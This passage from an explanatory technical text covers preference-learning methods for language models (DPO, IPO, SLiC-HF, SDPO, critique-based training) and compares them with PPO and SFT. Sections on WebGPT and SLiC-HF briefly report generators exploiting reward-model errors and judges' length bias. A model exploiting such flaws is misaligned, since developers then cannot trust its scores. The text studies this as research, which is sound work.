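When someone later asks a question, the developer adds the label "good" to the prompt.

Chain of Hindsight, a 2023 method, applies this idea directly to comparisons, without needing a reward model. It puts both outputs into one training text, with phrases that mark one as better and the other as worse, and trains the generator to predict the outputs but not the phrases.

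Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied conditioning to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They automatically scored each segment of the training text and put a marker in front of it to show whether its score passed a threshold. Prompting the trained model with the marker for good text reduced undesirable content, such as toxic language, by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining. The method requires scoring the whole training set, but not sampling from the language model during training.

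Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a generator would learn if it fitted the labels perfectly:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

Suppose the data contains outputs A, B and C in proportions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and only A and B are labeled "good". Asking for a good answer then produces A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, as filtering would. Training on the bad outputs doesn't change this target, although it may help a real network learn what separates good outputs from bad ones.

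The formula also explains why conditioning struggles to exceed the best quality in its data. If the labels are scores and A is labeled 2, a developer can ask for a 2 and get A. But if the data contains only B and C, the highest label is 1, and no training text shows what should follow a 2. The result of asking for a 2 then depends on how the network extrapolates. It might combine the best parts of several answers or produce something strange. A safer way to extend the range is to sample new outputs, label them and train again, which turns conditioning into another iterative selection method.

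Noisy labels are a further problem. Suppose raters call A good 90% of the time, B 80% and C 20%, because they sometimes miss the fabrication. A generator that fits these labels perfectly will still fabricate 27% of the time when prompted for a good answer. Filtering on single ratings has the same weakness. A reward model could average out the random part of this error before anyone applied a threshold.

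### Rewriting an answer after a critique

With selection and conditioning, a good output has to exist before training can use it. A written critique can help the generator produce one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used critiques in this way in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022):

1. The generator writes an answer.
2. A person writes a critique of it.
3. The generator reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
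4. A program picks the revision that best matches the critique.
5. SFT trains the generator to write that revision from the original prompt alone.

The loss is $-\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$, where $y_1$ is the revision. Scheurer and colleagues report that 100 critiques brought GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising. But revisions are not always good enough to imitate, as CH-Wang and colleagues found when they tried SFT on rewrites alone.

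Leaving the critique out of the prompt in the last step matters because people usually want a good answer on the first attempt. When Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts together in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the second attempts improved, but the first ones hardly did.

So they too train the generator to produce its revisions straight away, but weight each revision by how much it improves on the average first attempt. Their update is

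$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(R(x, y_1) - b\bigr)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\right],$$

where $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same prompt. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and after reading the critiques the generator gets all four revisions right. Each revision then has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If $b$ were the average reward of the revisions, as in standard GRPO, every weight would be zero, and the generator would learn nothing from four successful corrections. If each revision has a 95% chance of being correct, this happens to 81% of such groups.

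If the baseline $b$ is zero and the reward is 1 for correct revisions and 0 for incorrect ones, training is the same as SFT on the correct revisions. Song and colleagues treat this as the method of Scheurer's group. Incorrect revisions then have no effect, whereas with the baseline they get a negative weight. The version with a baseline did better in Song and colleagues' experiments.

The revisions are off-policy because the generator wrote them after reading an answer and a critique that won't be in the training prompt. An exact correction would multiply each weight by $\pi(y_1 \mid x) / \pi(y_1 \mid x, \text{answer}, \text{critique})$. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, it is about 0.00004, and a few rare outputs with large ratios would dominate the update. Song and colleagues left the correction out, which biased the gradient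 but made training more stable and gave better results.

Song and colleagues also used critiques more directly, by training the generator to predict the critique of its own answer. A critique is text, so unlike a ranking it can serve as an SFT target without conversion. This training directly teaches the generator to criticise answers, so any improvement in the answers themselves has to come through the shared weights. They report that both of their methods beat standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

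### Using the critique without a rewrite

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't ask for a revision. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), compares the generator's predictions with and without the feedback:

1. The generator writes an answer $y$.
2. It receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from a program that ran its code.
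3. With the feedback in its prompt, the same generator recomputes the next-token probabilities at every position in $y$.
4. Training moves the original probabilities towards the recomputed ones.

The loss adds up the divergence at each position:

$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The bar means that training treats the recomputed distribution as fixed. Otherwise the generator could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

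Suppose the answer is "The president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma", and the feedback is that Zuma left office in 2018. After "is", the generator might have given "Jacob" a probability of 0.6 and "Cyril" 0.3. With the feedback in the prompt, these could become 0.01 and 0.95. The update has the form of a policy gradient in which each possible next token has its own advantage, the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This advantage is −4.1 for "Jacob" and +1.2 for "Cyril", and it is close to zero for words the feedback hardly affects, such as "The president of". GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so it can't distinguish between tokens in this way, and that advantage would be zero if every answer in the group was wrong.

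SDPO is therefore partly supervised learning and partly reinforcement learning. It has a target for every token, as SFT does, but the text comes from the current generator. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called *distillation*, and the teacher is usually a stronger model. Here the teacher is the generator itself with more information in its prompt. (In practice Hübotter and colleagues made training more stable by using a slower-changing copy as the teacher and a symmetric version of the divergence.)

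An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SDPO on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback, reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. SDPO's advantage grew with the size of the model, probably because the method relies on the model to work out from the feedback what went wrong, and larger models are better at this.

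SDPO can also work when the only feedback is pass or fail. If at least one attempt at a question succeeds, SDPO uses the text of that attempt as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% this way, against 66.6% for GRPO, but the gap varied a lot. Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on five subjects with two models, and GRPO was ahead in three of the ten cases after five hours of training. Most of the average gain came from one model's chemistry results, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%.

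### How much information is in a critique?

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and less if its result is predictable. When 73% of raters prefer B to C, one rater's choice provides about 0.84 bits, and some of that is about the rater rather than the answers. A pass or fail result can provide far less: if the generator solves a problem 1% of the time, each attempt provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always "fail".

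A critique can supply much more information. If the generator gave the name "Cyril Ramaphosa" a probability of one in a thousand, a critique that supplies the name provides about 10 bits and also shows where the mistake was. Song and colleagues place critiques between scores, which are easy to collect but contain little information, and full demonstrations, which contain a lot but are hard to collect. Critiques may take little more time than comparisons, judging by how little time highlighting added for CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators.

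Counting bits overstates the value of critiques, because much of the information in a sentence is about its wording and does not help improve the answer. Rankings also provide more information when the whole set is counted, since an ordering of nine outputs can provide up to 18 bits.

Mistakes in critiques may also do more harm than mistakes in comparisons. One careless comparison has little effect on a reward model fitted to thousands of others. But a critic who wrongly says that the president is Jacob Zuma gives the generator a specific false answer to learn, and there may be no other critique of the same point to outweigh it.

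## Does direct preference optimisation remove the need for a reward model and reinforcement learning?

Filtering, conditioning and rewriting all produce an output for the generator to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the generator directly on a fixed set of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the objective that RLHF maximises. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

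### The derivation

RLHF starts from the scores and looks for the best generator $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$ divided by their sum $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved this formula for the score instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal generator writes A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, compared with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the reference model. The logarithms of the ratios of the optimal to the reference probabilities are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Adding $\log Z(x) = 0.77$ to each recovers the scores of 2, 1 and 0.

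Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs. When we subtract one score from the other, it cancels:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

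We can now put this gap into the loss for training a reward model, with the generator $\pi$ that we are training in place of $\pi^*$. The result is the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO relies on the fact that comparisons don't fix the overall level of reward scores, which is also why the scores are awkward to use with thresholds. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any set of Bradley–Terry scores, after subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt, can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some generator $\pi$. The constant also cancels in the Plackett–Luce formula, so DPO has a version for rankings of more than two responses.

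In practice, training works as follows:

1. The reference model writes pairs of outputs, and people choose the better one in each pair.
2. The program computes the log-probability of both outputs under the frozen reference model and under the current generator.
3. It computes the loss and updates the generator by ordinary backpropagation.

Developers often want to reuse a public dataset whose outputs came from a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred outputs and use the resulting model as the reference model, so that the reference model more closely resembles the model that produced the data.

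### A supervised loss without a target

DPO is supervised learning in the usual sense, with a fixed dataset, a label for each example and a classification loss. But the label only identifies the preferred response in a pair, and the loss doesn't treat that response as a text to reproduce. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the other response's falls by 6, the loss decreases.

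Direct preference optimisation undermines the first step of the argument for the pipeline. A ranking supplies no target output, but a supervised loss can train a generator without one by comparing two outputs. The lack of a target therefore doesn't mean that developers must fit a separate score first.

DPO also avoids having to differentiate through sampling. It trains on texts that already exist, and the probability that the generator gives to a fixed text changes smoothly with its weights.

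DPO still has a score, however. Anyone with the trained generator and the reference model can compute $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for any output, rated or not. This *implicit reward* is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO therefore has the same weaknesses as Bradley–Terry scores. In the swimming example, where the majority preferences form a cycle, no implicit reward can match all three majorities either.

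### The gradient and the answer nobody rated

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\bigl(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\bigr) \Bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Bigr].$$

The bracketed term combines SFT on the winner with the reversed loss on the loser. The factor in front works as it does in reward-model training and shrinks as the language model learns the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate, which is consistent with the problem of minimising the loser's log-probability directly.

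Suppose raters preferred B to C. At the start the generator equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. The gradients of $\log \pi(B)$ and $\log \pi(C)$ with respect to the logits of A, B and C are (−0.1, +0.7, −0.6) and (−0.1, −0.3, +0.4). Subtracting them leaves a very simple step:

$$0.5\,\beta \times (0,\; +1,\; -1)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.104, 0.516 and 0.380. The generator fabricates much less often. The step leaves A's logit unchanged, whereas SFT on B lowers it. A's probability rises by 4% only because the three probabilities have to sum to one, and the probability of another fabrication that nobody had rated would rise by the same proportion.

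DPO would stop here if 73 of every 100 raters preferred B to C. B's implicit reward is now 1 higher than C's, so the pushes from the 73 labels favouring B and the 27 favouring C balance. The odds of B against C are the same as in the RLHF optimum, but DPO has left A's probability at 10%, compared with 34% in that optimum.

The comparison slightly understates what DPO can do. A reward model that stored a separate score for every answer would also have learned nothing about A from this pair. Reward models score unrated answers by generalising from other prompts, and a real generator can do the same through its shared weights. But with a reward model, the generator writes A during training, gets a high score for it and becomes more likely to write it again. DPO has no such step, so A's probability rises only if training on other comparisons happens to raise it.

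DPO is also very sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. To match a 73% preference for B over C, it has to multiply the odds of B against C by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### A similar method with a margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published another way to train on comparisons in the same month as DPO. Their loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x).$$

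The left part raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's until the gap reaches a margin $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, training on B over C would move the logits in the same (0, +1, −1) direction until B was 2.7 times as likely as C. The right part is ordinary SFT on a reference output $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the generator from drifting, so the method doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model in memory.

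Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. One trains directly on the human comparisons. In the other, the generator writes eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model fitted to the human comparisons picks the winners and losers. The same ranking model judged how often the results beat human-written summaries:

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
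|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written summaries | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further SFT on winners of the human comparisons | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF on the human comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Most of the gain came from using losing summaries as well as winning ones, and fairly little from adding new samples. But the judge had helped choose the training pairs in the last row, and it may have been biased towards longer summaries. The direct version also still relied partly on a learned judge. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose when to stop.

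Human raters gave some independent support. When shown four summaries, they chose the one from SLiC-HF trained on ranked samples 73% of the time, the human-written one 13% of the time, and the SFT model's 5% of the time. They also preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time, though the two were about equal after controlling for length.

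### How the preferred output can become less likely

The DPO loss decreases as the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities grows, which can happen even while both probabilities fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen in a real network because the logits depend on a shared internal state, but it can't happen to B in the three-answer example, where each answer has its own logit.

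A toy model with a single number as its internal state is enough to show this. Suppose a generator answers a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When the state rises by 1, the logit of "No" rises by 1 and the logit of "Never" by 2, while the logit of "Yes" falls by 1. The state roughly measures how negative the answer is. A developer now trains the generator to prefer "No" to "Never". The only way to widen that gap is to lower the state, and lowering it by 1 has these effects:

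| Answer | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Never | −2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 3:1 to about 8:1, as the loss requires, but the generator now usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the winner and another as the loser. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" across ten prompts fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

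Their theory puts the cause in the geometry of the network's internal representations. The more closely the winner and loser resemble each other there, the more the winner tends to lose. For outputs of several tokens they summarise this with the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the positions of the winner and loser. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The sets with higher scores lowered the winners' probabilities more, without exception in the main experiments, and in the lowest-scoring sets the winners became more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one output into the other didn't predict the effect.

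In one worrying result, DPO made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, even though it was meant to make them safer. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to each harmful request, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of pairs, and in those pairs a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made them less likely to refuse at all.

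Adding an SFT term on the winner prevented the fall, much as SLiC-HF's extra term might. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and raised the refusal rate. This suggests that the choice of pairs contributes to the problem at least as much as the loss does. Closely matched pairs isolate a single fault, but they may also be the ones that cause displacement. That could be why CH-Wang and colleagues sometimes got degenerate models when they used the standard DPO loss on stepwise rewrites. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be harmless for general instruction-following, where DPO has often worked well.

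### When every label points the same way

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that doesn't depend on shared weights. If raters always prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices only with an infinite gap between the scores. The optimal generator then never writes C, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps it close to the model it started from. In the three-answer example, training with DPO only on comparisons that B wins would eventually push the probability of B towards 1 and those of both A and C towards 0.

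People rarely all prefer the same response, but preference datasets often make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer response B and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose B about half the time. If the developer collects only one label per pair, the result is always unanimous.

In theory, RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF overfits less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gaps between its scores finite. The reward model then doesn't fit the labels perfectly, and this protects the generator from overfitting. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

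Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability of winning a comparison, where RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds, which have no upper limit. The loss for one comparison is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The generator now has a fixed distance to move, and moving further raises the loss. With $\beta = 1$ and unanimous labels for B over C, the probabilities of A, B and C settle at about 0.105, 0.404 and 0.491. Azar and colleagues didn't test language models, but in tests with three abstract options they found that DPO converged on the winning option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

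The example also shows a drawback of IPO. The loss has reached zero, yet the generator still writes C more often than B, although every rater preferred B. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference model's log-odds, which isn't enough to put the winner ahead if the reference model strongly favoured the loser. One could reply that a strong penalty is supposed to have this effect, since the RLHF optimum would also keep C ahead of B at $\beta = 10$.

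Razin and colleagues saw likelihood displacement with IPO too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that this happens because DPO and IPO control the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference model.

### A failure with unlimited clean data

Better or more labels would help with some of these problems. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes one that remains even with unlimited labels, perfect training and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The problem arises because the derivation assumes that the generator can represent any distribution over outputs, including the optimum. A real network cannot do this, since it has far fewer weights than there are possible texts.

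Their example has three answers, here called X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. Y is the best. The generator has a single weight $t$ and writes X, Y and Z with probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. At the start $t = 0$, so each answer has a probability of one third and the average score is 2. Raising $t$ makes X more likely and Y less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of $t$ puts both X and Y ahead of Z, so the generator can't fit all three pairs at once:

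| Pair | True score gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $\beta t$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Z | 1 | $\beta t$ | 1 |
| Y over Z | 2 | $-\beta t$ | −2 |
| Y over X | 1 | $-2\beta t$ | −0.5 |

DPO has to compromise, and the result depends on how many comparisons there are for each pair. If nearly all of them are between X and Z, DPO settles near $\beta t = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities of X, Y and Z become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The second-best answer, X, is now the most likely, the best answer, Y, is the least likely, and the average score has fallen from 2 to 1.97. Raters were right to prefer X to Z, but this generator can favour X over Z only by making Y less likely.

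Two-stage RLHF avoids the mistake. The reward model can learn all three scores as long as some comparisons include Y, and unlimited data contains plenty of these even if their share is tiny. Reinforcement learning then sets $t$ according to its effect on the answers the generator writes, regardless of how often raters compared those answers. This lowers $t$ to about −0.05 and raises the average score to 2.02.

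DPO moves the wrong way only when the imbalance is fairly large. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, it moves in the right direction, to $\beta t \approx -0.43$, close to RLHF's −0.5. The direction reverses when comparisons between X and Z make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs share the rest equally.

Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to keep the generator close to the reference model, so that they can treat its implicit rewards as linear in its weights. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5, so the analysis may not describe ordinary DPO runs accurately. The failure in this example doesn't depend on the approximation, because the implicit reward gaps are exactly linear in $t$. At $\beta = 1$, DPO on comparisons of X and Z alone would lower the average score further, to 1.85. But a result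 for one weight may not carry over to a model with billions, and the example doesn't show how often a real language model faces such a forced trade-off.

### Repairing DPO with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(x, y)$ to the implicit reward of each output in the training data. These numbers can absorb the parts of the true scores that the generator can't represent. Without a restriction they could explain all the comparisons by themselves and leave the generator nothing to learn, so AuxDPO requires that

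$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[\delta(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] = 0,$$

averaged over prompts. The left side is the policy gradient with $\delta$ as the reward. The condition therefore allows only adjustments that, used as rewards, would give reinforcement learning no reason to move the generator.

In the example, this means X and Y must get the same adjustment. Setting $\beta t = -0.5$ and raising both X and Y by 1.5 relative to Z then fits all three true gaps exactly, and RLHF also gives −0.5. Since every pair fits, the number of comparisons for each pair no longer affects the result, as long as Y appears in some of them. In practice, AuxDPO estimates the condition from the training data and uses a penalty that enforces it only approximately.

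Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 52.0% against 46.6%. These good results don't confirm the explanation, because the extra numbers in AuxDPO might also help by absorbing noisy labels. The team also compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, not with the RLHF pipeline it is meant to imitate.

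### Which model is too limited?

Gopalan and colleagues' example gives the reward model an advantage, because it can represent the true scores while the generator can't represent the best distribution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens in the other cases. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and judge each method by the true score minus the KL penalty:

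| Can the reward model represent the true scores? | Can the generator represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and RLHF can fall short |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both models have the same limits |

The case in the third row is realistic. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter generator. A small reward model may miss distinctions that the large generator could have learned directly from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning can't restore them. In the second row's case, collecting new comparisons on the generator's current outputs doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so.

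Shi and colleagues also find an advantage for RLHF when both models are adequate but data is limited. Suppose the score depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. A reward model trained to use few features can find the ones that matter, with an error that shrinks roughly like $k \log d / n$ for $n$ comparisons. In the paper's construction, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, because rewriting the score in terms of the generator's probabilities hides its simple structure. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 83, so DPO could need dozens of times as much data, although the formulas leave out constants that might change this considerably. The advantage also depends on training the reward model to use few features, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't explicitly require.

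## Which approach does better in direct comparisons, and what does each cost?

In published experiments, training on comparisons has usually beaten SFT alone. Results comparing PPO with DPO have been less consistent, as the theory would suggest, and have depended on the data, the tuning and the judge. Few experiments gave every method the same information, so some of the gaps are due more to extra feedback than to a better method.

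### Human feedback against SFT, 2020 to 2022

The earliest comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family, so their absolute scores are outdated. The comparisons are still useful because people judged the outputs, which has since become less common.

Stiennon and colleagues trained generators to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter PPO generator to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. The PPO summaries were also longer, so they could cover more of the post. Using a logistic regression, the team estimated that raters would prefer them about 65% of the time at equal length. Length explained about a third of the gap between the PPO generator and the supervised one of the same size. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top score to 45% of the PPO summaries, 20% of the supervised ones and 23% of the human-written ones.

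The supervised generator had learned only from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, without any information from the paid comparisons, which took thousands of hours to collect. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to spend the same hours collecting careful demonstrations, but they decided that this was too expensive. PPO also had a smaller unfair advantage because the team stored the weights more precisely in its runs than in the supervised ones. They estimate that this was equivalent to having less than 20% more parameters.

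Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of InstructGPT with SFT has the same problem. In their most quoted result, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned at all, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning does better than supervised training.

More demonstrations would not necessarily have closed the gap. The team also fine-tuned two GPT-3 models, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about as many from T0, which are both public collections of language tasks. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while customers mainly wanted open-ended writing.

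The comparisons may also be biased because raters were judging models trained on their own labels. A model could learn the habits of a few dozen contractors and look better to them than to anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also used raters who had produced no training data, and these raters ranked the models in much the same way. In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. So the bias exists but seems small, at least among contractors the same company had selected and instructed.

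### Imitation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on one task, in which GPT-3 models searched the web through a text-only browser and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing this task and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The first method was SFT on the demonstrations. The other two used the same kind of reward model, one to train the generator with PPO and the other to pick the best of 64 answers from the SFT generator.

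At 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the PPO generator to the SFT one 58% of the time, and best-of-64 to the SFT generator 68% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO generator added little over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n won:

- It used far more computation for each answer.
- It could visit many different websites and judge afterwards which visits had been useful.
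- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by SFT and best-of-n generators, so PPO may have found its errors more easily.
- PPO needs careful tuning and best-of-n doesn't.

They also report that tuning the SFT baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. This is a reason to doubt any large win over an untuned baseline.

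WebGPT allows a rough estimate of the missing equal-budget comparison. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the generator's average score by about 0.13, on a scale where a one-point lead means winning 73% of the time. PPO's 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32, or about 2.5 doublings. If the trend continued, SFT would need about 34,000 demonstrations to match PPO and over 300,000 to match best-of-64. The reward models used only about 16,000 comparisons for training. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests that comparisons were good value on a task where every demonstration took a whole browsing session.

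Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit test, the team hired new contractors who had played no part in training the model, gave them minimal instructions and removed the references from the model's answers.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

By early 2024 DPO models often led academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude, the best-known commercial systems, used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had been running PPO badly. They found that the most important changes were rescaling the advantages within each batch, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the generator instead of freezing it. With these changes PPO beat DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to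 programming.

On CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system from DeepMind, solved 16.4%. But AlphaCode was a different model with different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PPO.

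Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust DPO. Suppose the reference model writes two answers half the time each and never writes a third, and raters prefer the first to the second. A generator that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability and the first doesn't. RLHF can't produce this generator, because the KL penalty is infinite if the generator ever writes an answer that the reference model never writes.

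The example proves that the DPO loss allows a bad solution, but not that training would reach it. If each answer had its own logit, the third answer's logit would stay at zero, but shared weights can change this. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one response outside the comparison data from 0.11 to 0.23. They also found that DPO did better on a real safety dataset when its training pairs were more like the generator's own outputs.

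*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on a wide range of datasets and tests, and varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. A later survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), summarises the results as an 8% improvement from better preference data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. On these figures, a developer with a limited budget would do better to improve the preference data before the algorithm.

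### Newer comparisons, 2025 and 2026

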